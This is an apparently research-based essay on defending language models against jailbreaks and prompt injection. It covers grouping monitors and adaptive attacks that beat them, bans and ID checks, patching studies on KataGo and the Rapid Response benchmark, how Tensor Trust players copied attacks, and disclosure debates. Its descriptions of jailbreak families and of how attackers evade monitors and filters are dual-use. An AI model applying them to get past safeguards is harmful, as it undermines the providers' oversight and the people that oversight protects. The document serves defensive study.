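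Sabolić and colleagues tested the same kind of monitor against programs that search for a jailbreak by refining a prompt over thousands of queries. The methods Boundary Point Jailbreaking and PAIR succeeded for 77% and 80% of the harmful requests, respectively, against a classifier that judged each query separately. Adding the grouping monitor reduced these figures to 0% and 9%. Attackers who adapted their methods to the monitor still succeeded, in some tests every time.

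The comparison with images is discouraging because both kinds of monitor stopped the standard attacks but failed against adapted ones. The monitors still make an attack harder, because the attacker has to know about the defence and prepare for it. People who paste a jailbreak from a forum usually do neither, but the person who wrote the jailbreak may have done both.

A grouping monitor can also refuse harmless requests from other users. In the version that Sabolić and colleagues built, once the second model judges a group harmful, the monitor refuses every later request that falls into it. Those requests can include ordinary questions on a similar subject, and an attacker may cause such refusals on purpose, as with Rejectron.

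### Bans

Providers ban accounts on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, and 1.45 million in the previous six months.

These ban counts don't measure how many people attacked Claude, because Anthropic also bans accounts that were created in countries where it doesn't offer its services or that break its terms in other ways, and one person can own thousands of accounts. A ban also leaves the model unchanged, so a jailbreak that worked for the banned user works for the next person who tries it, unless the developer patches it.

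Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, takes the low success rate as a sign that appeals are almost pointless. It assumes that most people who appealed were developers and other heavy users who depended on Claude for work.

The figures don't show how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, or 0.4% of the total. If it decided those appeals correctly, that is a minimum, because some wrongly banned users never appeal. If the 10.6% success rate among appeals applied to every ban, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. The true number is probably lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal than the operators of fake accounts, but it could be higher if Anthropic also rejected many valid appeals.

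Bans on shared accounts can affect people who weren't involved in the abuse. In the fraudulent networks Anthropic described, resellers mixed the AI companies' traffic with requests from unrelated customers to make detection harder. Those customers were also using Claude through a forbidden route, but they weren't necessarily part of the campaign.

### Identity checks and vetted access

A ban is more effective if the person can't easily open another account. Anthropic has begun asking some users for a government photo ID and a selfie, and its help page says it doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. The attacker in the earlier example would then need 100 people willing to show their documents, or 100 convincing forgeries, instead of $26. Forgers have used masks and deepfakes against ID.me, but each attempt takes more effort than buying a code.

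The checks burden honest users, who must give their IDs and selfies to an outside company, Persona. Persona holds the data, and its contract with Anthropic limits what it can do with them. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates object to AI companies gathering identity data from millions of people as a condition of access. It adds that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about concentrating such data with vendors. Anthropic hasn't said what share of users will face the check.

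Some providers reserve their models' most sensitive abilities for vetted users. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the company's aim to make advanced security tools broadly available to defenders, with more access for users who have earned more trust. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic was more restrictive with Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, and gave access to only about 40 organisations.

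Vetting reduces the number of people who can look for failures or replay them, and it gives each of them something to lose, as the guard does in Goodfellow's face recognition example. But approved users can also get answers that the model would refuse to give others, which makes their accounts more valuable to thieves. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members of OpenAI's programme must pass a government ID check. Since September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, so that a thief can't get in with just a password. Members who don't comply return to standard access.

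Vetting also has to separate defenders from attackers who ask for the same things. OpenAI says on a help page for its Daybreak programme that it considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. An independent researcher may find such criteria harder to meet than a large company would.

### The price of keeping a history

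A monitor that compares queries has to store something about them. For images, Chen and colleagues calculated that keeping a 100-hour history would cost the provider at most $0.14 a month per user. Their system stores the encoder's lists of numbers instead of the pictures. This reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because anyone who has the encoder and a particular picture can check whether a user submitted something like it.

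Monitors that group text conversations need more user data because the second language model has to read the suspicious ones. They keep excerpts of these conversations and place text from different users side by side. People who discuss an illness or a legal dispute with a chatbot may object to this even if no employee reads the excerpts.

A shorter history protects privacy better but helps patient attackers. If the attacker waited for old queries to expire before each ban, the best adapted attack on the image detector would take more than a year with the 100-hour history and about 40 days with a ten-hour history. Some attackers do persist for a long time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that sophisticated groups continually test the company's safeguards and try to get around them.

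A provider also loses customers when it enforces its rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

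## Patching: a Go program and a benchmark of jailbreak defences

A patch, unlike a ban, is meant to remove the failure itself, but patches vary in scope. The narrowest stops only the exact input that somebody reported, for instance by adding it to a blocklist. It is quick to make and blocks very few legitimate queries, but an attacker can get around it by changing a word. A broader patch also stops close variants, such as the same jailbreak used with a different harmful request. The broadest is meant to stop the whole class of failure, including versions that nobody has tried yet.

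A developer can check the first two kinds by resending old attacks and altered copies of them. The third kind needs a harder test, in which someone looks for new ways to attack the patched model. Researchers have run this test repeatedly on KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

### One trick closed, another found

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players may also pass, and the game ends when both do.

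In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that had learned by playing against itself. The attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could query to predict KataGo's replies. It first found a way to get KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, which won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead.

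The researchers then added a rule that KataGo may not pass until passing can no longer change the result. The trick failed in all 1,000 games against this version. The patched program won 46% of its games against the unpatched one, so the rule weakened it only slightly. The rule stops the whole class of failure because every version of the trick depends on KataGo passing too early, and a programmer can define "too early" exactly.

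But the rule did not fix other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the patched program, and the attacker learned a different trick. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as human amateurs easily do. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

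Searching for longer helps KataGo only a little. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97% of games to the new attacker. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker is otherwise a poor player, and Tony Wang, a Go novice on the research team, beat it easily.

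### Learning the trick by hand

Training the attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or six years on one graphics processor, but copying its trick took much less. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied records of the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Pelrine beat the strongest bot on the Go server KGS in 14 of 15 games. In the other game Pelrine also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a top human player would almost never lose. Mezha.Media reported that Pelrine told the Financial Times the trick is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

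Pelrine had to respond to the bot's moves and no two games were the same, so this isn't replay in the strict sense. People copy a plan, and a blocklist of positions would be of little use against it. The plan also works on other programs. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, another strong program, at 4,096 visits, and other people have used it to beat several more. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero because it was still predicting KataGo's replies. A person who understood the plan could adapt it better than the program that had discovered it.

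### Three attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began to patch the weakness in mid-December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with the trick already under way. The original attacker's results got steadily worse. Against a network released in May 2023, it won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against patched networks. Its win rate rose again, to 47% with KataGo using 4,096 visits, through a slightly different version of the same trick.

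Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed Wu's patch for another year and tested two more defences.

Wu had kept adding positions, including some that Go players had found online, but a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 network. A second attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to set up a recapture that a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids. The second attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more deeply. Wu added positions from both attacks in February 2024. By May, another version of the ring trick was beating the newest network.

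The second defence automated this contest. The researchers trained KataGo against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, a far larger share than in Wu's patch.

For the third defence, the researchers trained a new Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network, the type KataGo used. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might be why KataGo misjudged large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly.

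| Version | Original ring attack | New attack, 4,096 visits | New attack, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's patch, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Wu's patch, May 2024 | 0% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | a few per cent | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | – | 78% |

The figures are the share of games the attacker won. None of the three defences stops the whole class of attacks, although people can explain the right response to a beginner. All three look successful against the original attack, so a developer who tested only that attack would have declared the problem solved.

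The patches made new attacks harder to find, but they helped less when the program searched less. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker that had not played against the versions from the first eight rounds. It won 81% of games against the ninth version at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, whereas the original attacker had beaten the unpatched program almost every time. At 256 visits, the fresh attacker was winning over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unpatched KataGo.

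The nine rounds also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the unpatched KataGo won 66% of its games against the version produced by those rounds. Wu's patch used far fewer special games to avoid such a loss of strength. A caveat to the transformer result is that the program had relatively little training and its attacker used more than four times as much. The result still shows that convolutional networks aren't the only ones with this weakness.

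Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, later combined the two designs by alternating convolutional and transformer layers, and tested the result on 24 of the original attacker's games. The estimated chance that the attack would work fell from 70% with convolutional layers alone to 24%. These were recorded games, so the test is like the one in the first column of the table, where the other defences scored even better. According to its update log, KataGo's training moved to transformers in August 2026 because they are stronger and more efficient. Judging by the earlier transformer, this change alone probably did not remove the weakness.

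### A benchmark for fast patches

In the nine rounds of training in the Go experiments, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. This suggests that a developer might let attackers find new attacks and concentrate on patching quickly.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on language models in *Rapid Response*. They were reacting to a series of defences meant to resist all jailbreaks. People had publicly broken several of these defences within hours of release.

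The benchmark uses six families of jailbreak. In two of them, a second language model writes the attack, either by refining one prompt or by gradually steering a conversation towards a forbidden subject. The other four hide the request in a writing or coding task, ask the model to give a warning instead of refusing, fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, or put the request into a cipher. The targets are GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each behind a filter that checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model.

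The test goes as follows:

1. The defender receives a few successful jailbreaks from each family, in some tests only one.
2. A language model summarises how each example works and writes variants of it that ask for other harmful things, about 1,000 per family.
3. The defender updates the filter, or the prompt, using the examples, the variants and a set of harmless queries.
4. The researchers measure how often new attacks from the same families succeed, and how often altered versions do. An altered version might use a different cipher or misspell sensitive words.
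5. They also measure how often the system refuses ordinary queries, taken from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

Step 2, generating variants, matters most for the strongest method. When the defender only repeated the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the same and altered attacks. With all the variants, this fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

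### Five ways to update the defence

The five methods differed mainly in how well they carried over to altered attacks.

| Method | What the update does | Results on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | Trains the filter on the examples and variants | Best of the five |
| Text patterns | Adds search patterns that match the known attacks | Much worse than on unaltered attacks |
| Similarity classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Much worse than on unaltered attacks |
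| Examples for the filter | Shows the filter the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt | Held up better than the patterns |
| Added reminder | Appends a text to the user's prompt that neutralised a similar attack | Sometimes better than on unaltered attacks |

With one example per attack family, retraining the filter cut the success rate more than 240-fold on the same kinds of attack and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. Text patterns also cut the success rate more than 15-fold on the same kinds of attack, but they worked less well when the attacker changed the wording or format. A developer who tested only the same kinds of attack might therefore have chosen text patterns for their simplicity.

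All five methods made the system refuse more ordinary queries, though Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable. The retrained filter added the fewest refusals, partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. They also note that it was trained on harmless queries from the same collection they used for the test, which probably made its results look better than they should.

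That collection also favoured the defender because its publishers had already removed inappropriate content. A low refusal rate on the remaining queries is weak evidence of how often the defence would refuse legitimate queries that resemble attacks, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

A 15-fold reduction helps a lot against people who copy a jailbreak and change it slightly. If an altered attack used to work half the time and now works one time in 30, someone who needed two attempts on average now needs 30, and many people will give up or reach a rate limit first. The figure is less informative about determined attackers, because the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance and didn't adapt them to the updated filter. In Go, attackers that did adapt went from winning no games to winning most of them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the system responds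 may design attacks to exploit it. An attacker might also try to provoke refusals, as with Rejectron, by submitting jailbreaks that resemble harmless requests.

The more recent *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports even better scores, using a small trained add-on for an existing model. Three jailbreak methods succeeded on all 100 sampled requests without the add-on and on none with it. No successes in 100 independent trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, which would be high for a service with many attackers.

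### Patches for failures that nobody notices

Rapid response can start only once the developer knows about a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, but not in time to stop it. That is plausible where answers appear word by word as the model writes them, or where a thorough check is too slow or expensive to run first. But the benchmark always gives the defender at least one successful attack from every family tested. A real monitor may miss an unfamiliar kind of attack, leaving the developer with no example to build a patch from.

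How much this matters depends on how widely people share the jailbreak. Suppose a popular one succeeds 1,000 times a day, the monitor has a 1% chance of detecting each success, and a patch takes one day to deploy. The monitor will detect the jailbreak after about 100 successes, or two and a half hours. Another 1,000 will follow before the patch is deployed. Deploying the patch in half a day would prevent 500 successes, while doubling the monitor's chance of detection would prevent only about 50.

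If the monitor detects only one success in 10,000, detecting the jailbreak takes ten days on average, so a faster patch hardly helps.

Someone who keeps a jailbreak private is much harder to catch. If each successful use has a 1% chance of being detected, a person who uses it five times has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. Replay therefore helps the defender, because each copy is another chance to discover the failure. This works only if the chances are independent. If the monitor has a blind spot for that kind of attack, it may miss even the thousandth copy.

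Developers can also learn about failures from the people who find them. Peng and colleagues recommend rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and say that rapid response works better if most finders are well-meaning and use methods similar to malicious users' methods. They add that people may try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous. That would give the developer some warning.

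Patching is not enough when a single successful attack does the damage. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response suitable mainly where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series of exchanges with the jailbroken model. If one answer contains everything the attacker was missing, a patch an hour later helps only against later attackers. Similarly, if a prompt injection on a web page makes an AI agent send a confidential file to a stranger, a patch can't bring the file back, although it may protect thousands of other users from the same page.

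### Fast patching in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now include rapid response in their security plans. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against the use of its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described three parts: making jailbreaks harder, detecting them when they happen, and improving the defences over time. The first part relies on classifiers that check what users send and what the model writes.

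For the second part, Anthropic pays people who find universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. The programme is also supposed to test whether the company's monitoring notices the attempts, which addresses the main assumption in the benchmark. It also gives people one official place to report jailbreaks already circulating publicly.

Anthropic reports that government testers from the US and UK built a system that refines attacks automatically, and that it turned a known but less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. The company used the result to improve its safeguards. The retrained Go attackers likewise started from a trick that no longer worked, so an incomplete patch may leave the attacker with a good starting point.

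Companies can also allow for failures they haven't found yet. Anthropic gave the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model a larger safety margin than those for other models, and expects to adjust the classifiers with experience. However, there has been a dispute over fixing one jailbreak in that model.

OpenAI uses a similar loop for its Atlas browser's agent, which reads web pages and acts on the user's behalf. When Atlas launched in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI announced a security update with a retrained model and stronger surrounding safeguards, after its automated testing had found a new class of prompt injection. The company uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model through trial and error. According to ITPro, OpenAI then trains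 new versions of the agent against the best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently work.

This closely resembles the nine rounds of training in Go. Unlike waiting for real attacks, it lets the developer patch a failure before it harms anyone. It has the same weakness as the Go training, because the patched agent has been shown to withstand only the attacker it trained with. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). Players of the online game Tensor Trust patch by hand in much the same way, attacking one another's prompts and rewriting their own defences.

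How long a patch takes depends largely on what the developer has to change. A blocklist entry can take effect at once. Retraining a filter, as in the benchmark, is a small job involving one pass over roughly 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, so most of the delay would come from testing and approval. Changing the main model is much slower. Wu's patch, which worked through KataGo's ordinary training, took about five months to reduce the original attacker to no wins in 50 games. KataGo's developers publish every network, so anyone still running an old one remains exposed. A company that hosts its own model can replace it for all users at once, unless it has released the model's weights.

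### Whether patching ever finishes

Suppose a model has 100 separate failures, and each query by an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting any particular one. The error rate r is then one in 10,000, so attackers need 10,000 queries on average to find the first failure. If the developer patches each failure as soon as somebody finds it, the next one takes longer to find. It takes an average of 100,000 queries when ten failures are left and a million when one is left. Finding all 100 takes about 5.2 million queries, more than half of them spent on the last ten failures. That is not many for a popular service, so patching would eventually finish.

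If patches also cause new failures, the developer needs more of them. The number rises from 100 to 200 if every second patch creates a failure, and to 1,000 if nine in ten do. If every patch creates one, the stock of failures never shrinks, however quickly the developer responds. Patches must remove more failures than they add. If each patch stops five related failures and every second patch creates one, the developer needs only about 22. In the long run, stopping variants of a failure therefore matters more than patching quickly.

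The Go results are better explained by a very large stock of existing weaknesses than by patches creating new ones. In the nine rounds of training, each new version of KataGo could still beat all the earlier attackers, given a modest amount of search, so later patches didn't undo earlier ones. The final attacker could beat every earlier version of KataGo. If the last patches had created the weakness it used, it would probably have done worse against versions from before those patches. This isn't conclusive, because the final attacker descended from all the earlier ones and may have used different tricks against different opponents.

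Ordinary training seems to change which failures exist. Wang and colleagues found that their ring attack worked well on a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but not on a much earlier one, and that an attack developed against the earliest network didn't carry over to the later ones. A program that keeps learning may therefore develop new weaknesses for reasons unrelated to the patches.

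Both groups of Go researchers think patching might still succeed with enough effort. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more training of this kind would make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a full defence, and that more efficient ways of finding attacks would help. They also suggest training a program against a wider variety of opponents than copies of itself. Nine rounds were too few to test these ideas, and the attackers kept finding rings of slightly different shapes and sizes that a human would consider the same problem.

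Language models have far more possible inputs than Go programs do, and their developers replace them often. Each new model may fail in new ways. A developer can reuse old attacks as tests and training examples, which should keep known jailbreaks from working again, but has to search for unknown ones again with every model.

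## Tensor Trust: a game whose players could copy the attacks they received

A developer can test a patch by resending old attacks, but anyone else who has the text of an attack can send it to a system that lacks the patch. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, measured how often people did each in Tensor Trust, an online game. Players use a language model to guard a virtual bank account and try to break into one another's accounts. They can read the full text of every attack on their account.

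### How the game works

Researchers led by a group at UC Berkeley released the game Tensor Trust in 2023 to collect prompt injections. Each player chooses a secret access code and writes instructions that go before and after whatever a visitor types (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, *Tensor Trust*, 2023). The model should reply "access granted" to anyone who enters the code and to nobody else.

An attacker sees neither the code nor the instructions and can submit any text. The attack succeeds only if the model's entire reply is "access granted", regardless of capitalization and surrounding punctuation. A successful attacker takes up to 10% of the account's balance. If the attack fails, the owner earns a small reward. Some attacks, called hijacks, make the model grant access without the code. Others get it to reveal the code, which the attacker then enters.

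Each account has a history that lists who attacked it, when, whether the attack succeeded and how much money it took. The owner can open an entry to read the full attack and the model's reply. Toyer and colleagues wanted owners to test new defences against old attacks. They also expected players to copy successful attacks, so that each strategy would spread until most active accounts could resist it.

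Strategies spread in waves. Soon after the game's release, leading players were reusing the same attacks on weakly defended accounts further down the rankings. In response, the designers restricted what high-ranked players could send to such accounts, for example by banning vowels.

### Attacks that players did and did not receive

The public record of the game contains 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024. About 416,000 of them targeted other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest were tests, mostly by players of their own defences.

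Players could have come across a popular attack elsewhere, so counting how often they reused attacks would not show that they had copied them from their histories. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore matched each text a player received with up to five others that players had sent in the previous 24 hours to accounts with the same language model and roughly the same balance. The player had never used the matched texts and did not receive them in the next two weeks. If players were just using popular texts, they should have used the received and matched texts about equally often.

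| What happened when the player received the text | Number of cases | Player used it on someone else within a week |
|---|---|---|
| It broke the player's defence | 13,839 | 10.0% |
| It made the model reveal the code | 7,164 | 7.4% |
| Near-miss | 9,621 | 1.0% |
| It failed | 215,205 | 0.72% |
| Never received (matched texts) | 1,220,305 | 0.03% |

The gap between successful attacks and matched texts was 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points, depending on how the researchers adjusted for each text's popularity and identity. Failed attacks no longer had an advantage over matched texts in the strictest comparison.

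Players did not pick up their attackers' other texts, which they should have done if they had learned the attacks by talking to their attackers. Rivalries explain part of the result, since leaving out pairs of players who had repeatedly attacked each other lowered the estimate from 8.8 to 5.4 points.

In a near-miss, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words, so the game counted the attack as a failure. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study read 69% of a sample of these replies as granting access, and another 29% as partly granting it. After adjustment, players still reused near-misses about as rarely as ordinary failures, so they seem to have copied attacks that the game had counted as successes.

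Players also copied attacks quickly. Of the successful attacks they reused within two weeks, 81% were first reused within a day, so a patch that takes a day to deploy would come too late to stop most first copies.

### Who copied, and what it gained them

The 10% average combines players who hardly ever copied with players who often did. Those who had attacked nobody in the previous week were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks that week, the difference was 17.4 points. Being attacked successfully did not make players more likely to attack someone in the following week, but it affected which text they used.

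Chen, Zheng and Zhu conclude that receiving an attack rarely led newcomers to start attacking. The game is only a limited test of this, because it invites everyone to attack from the start. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only 77 had received an attack before first attacking someone. More than a thousand other accounts received attacks and never attacked anyone. This supports the conclusion, though many of their owners may have stopped playing.

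The researchers also worked backwards from about 300,000 attacks to see whether the attacker had received the text before first using it.

| Where the attacker's text came from | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the same text earlier | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Received a similar text earlier | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| First player to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
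| Others had used it, source unknown | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

At these rates, a player needed about six attempts per success with a received text and about 24 with a new one. Copying therefore cut the attempts needed to roughly a quarter, although some of the difference may come from the copying players' skill or choice of accounts. The 23.2% covers cases in which the player had received the text first, which doesn't prove that the player copied it. Some texts passed through several players in this way, and the longest chain had seven successive targets.

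Each Tensor Trust player writes their own defence, so a copied attack has to beat a different one each time, but a jailbreak copied from a forum usually faces the same model and filters it beat before. Copied attacks may therefore be more useful against a widely used chatbot than they are in the game.

### What owners did after a breach

The researchers examined 12,531 cases in which an attack family (a group of texts with nearly the same wording) broke into an account for the first time. Owners returned to the game within a week in only 27% of these cases. When they returned, they changed their defence within a week of the breach in 78% of cases, tested the attack on their own defence in 42%, and used the attack or a close variant on another player in 45%.

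The 78% partly reflects how often active players revise their defences anyway. When absent owners are included, 17% of breaches were followed by a change within a day, only 3.3 percentage points more than after failed attacks on the same player.

The changes made the accounts safer. The exact text that had broken a defence worked again 86% of the time before a change (a repeatability q of about 0.86) and 36% of the time afterwards. These figures pool all later attacks, and the attacks before and after the change come partly from different accounts.

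To check that the attacks weren't becoming less effective everywhere, Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared each account with other defenders over the same periods. In 218 cases with attacks both before and after the change, the family's success rate fell from 54% to 24% against the owner who had changed the defence, and from 30% to 28% against everyone else. The first fall is 28 points larger than the second. Their main estimate of this difference, which weights the cases by how precisely each measures the effect, is 24.5 points, with a 95% interval of 13 to 36.

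This estimate rests on 203 cases, and five attack families account for 45% of the weight. Owners also chose when to change their defences, and attackers chose whether to return. Even so, the fall is large enough to suggest that many repairs worked. The rate against other players barely changed, so each repair protected only one account.

### Copying outside the game

Tensor Trust rewards attacking, its stakes are virtual, and its players chose to join a hacking game. People who receive attacks elsewhere, such as a shop owner reading the logs of a customer-service bot, have much less reason to reuse them. Nobody assigned attacks to players at random, and the data don't show whether a player opened a particular entry in the history. The findings are therefore better evidence about which attacks active attackers copy than about how often an ordinary victim would copy one.

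People share attacks outside the game too. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 accounts had shared online over about a year. Most accounts shared only one. Five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

Copying also makes attacks more predictable. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how jailbreaks spread during 2023, partly from users' votes on a jailbreak website. A detector retrained weekly on its own verdicts missed 0.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Without retraining, it missed 4% of attacks. The researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

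On the web, people copy prompt injections that rarely work. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found 15,387 injections in web pages and server responses. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, partly because some sites used one template on hundreds of pages. Site owners had placed most of the injections on their own sites, often to disrupt AI programs that collect their content. In tests on 13 models, the injections succeeded at most 8% of the time. Tensor Trust players were much more selective about what they copied, perhaps because they could see an attack's result and the money taken, whereas site owners usually can't see whether an injection has worked.

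The game's language models date from 2023, but its attacks still work on some newer ones. When Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on Tensor Trust attacks in *IH-Challenge* (2026), the model failed on 14% or 24% of them, depending on which type of message carried the defender's instructions. Further training reduced these failure rates to 6% and 9%. Newer attacks can transfer between models too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a large public competition, reports that most successful attacks suited only one model and task, but a significant minority worked on several after minimal changes.

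### Whether to publish the text of an attack

Owners could use Tensor Trust's attack history both to repair their defences and to copy a working attack for use on others. Among owners who both changed their defence and used the attack within a week, 29% used the attack first.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest that a security tool could describe an attack's technique and the instruction it defeated without showing the attack's full text. The tool could also let owners run the attack against a new defence without letting them copy it, or release the text only after a repair. They present these as ideas to test, and acknowledge that a summary may still teach the technique and that withholding the text may slow repairs.

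The Tensor Trust data give some reason to worry about summaries. After a near-miss, players rarely reused the exact text, but they were about as likely to try a similar one as after a success. They may have learned the technique without copying the words. They may instead have learned from a later attack, since 58% of near-misses came less than an hour before the same attacker broke in, usually with a different text.

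Releasing the text after a repair is also risky, because a reworded attack may still work. Shen and colleagues found that a November 2023 update to ChatGPT blocked most of the jailbreaks they had collected. They then raised the success rate of the most effective ones from 48% to 86% by changing 10% of the words.

Some researchers already withhold the text of attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) briefly describes 28 jailbreaks but omits the full prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends telling developers how their model failed but keeping the exact prompts for authorised reviewers, partly because developers might otherwise fix only the published examples.

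The case for full disclosure is that companies may ignore a problem they can keep quiet. In his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier recalls that software companies dismissed reports without details as "theoretical" and began fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. He accepts giving a company time to prepare a patch, but only if the researcher can credibly threaten to publish afterwards.

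Researchers who report jailbreaks privately still have trouble getting answers. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) says that two reports to Anthropic brought no meaningful feedback, while OpenAI thanked the researchers and passed their findings on. Shen and colleagues notified five organisations, one of which had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. A company can fix a problem without replying, as OpenAI's November 2023 update suggests, but without a reply, outsiders can't tell whether it will.

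How well Schneier's argument applies to AI depends on how easily defenders can use the information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publishing software flaws often helps defenders because a patch is quick to make, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. It contrasts this with a method published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

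Tensor Trust is more like the locks, because each owner has to repair a separate account and many repairs are incomplete. A hosted chatbot is more like ordinary software, though reworded attacks may still get past a patch. This favours sending the company the full text immediately and giving the public only a description at first, with a deadline for publishing the rest so that the company can't ignore the report.

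Withholding a jailbreak protects nobody if attackers already have it. *Blind Compliance* (2026) prints one in full partly because jailbreaks circulate freely among the people who use them. Toyer and colleagues gave a similar reason for naming the chatbots on which their adapted attacks had worked, which was that jailbreak websites had more recent attacks than their paper. They also published almost all of the game's attacks and defences, with the players' consent. Other researchers now use those attacks to test defences, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu used the same data to study copying.

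## Anthropic's Fable and the demand to block every jailbreak

In June 2026, a report of one jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released three days earlier. The model was available again within three weeks, after Anthropic patched its filters. Officials, the company and security researchers disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and whether a single jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model.

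Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Everyone else could use Fable 5, which has filters that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. When a filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead and Anthropic tells the user. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic to both models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

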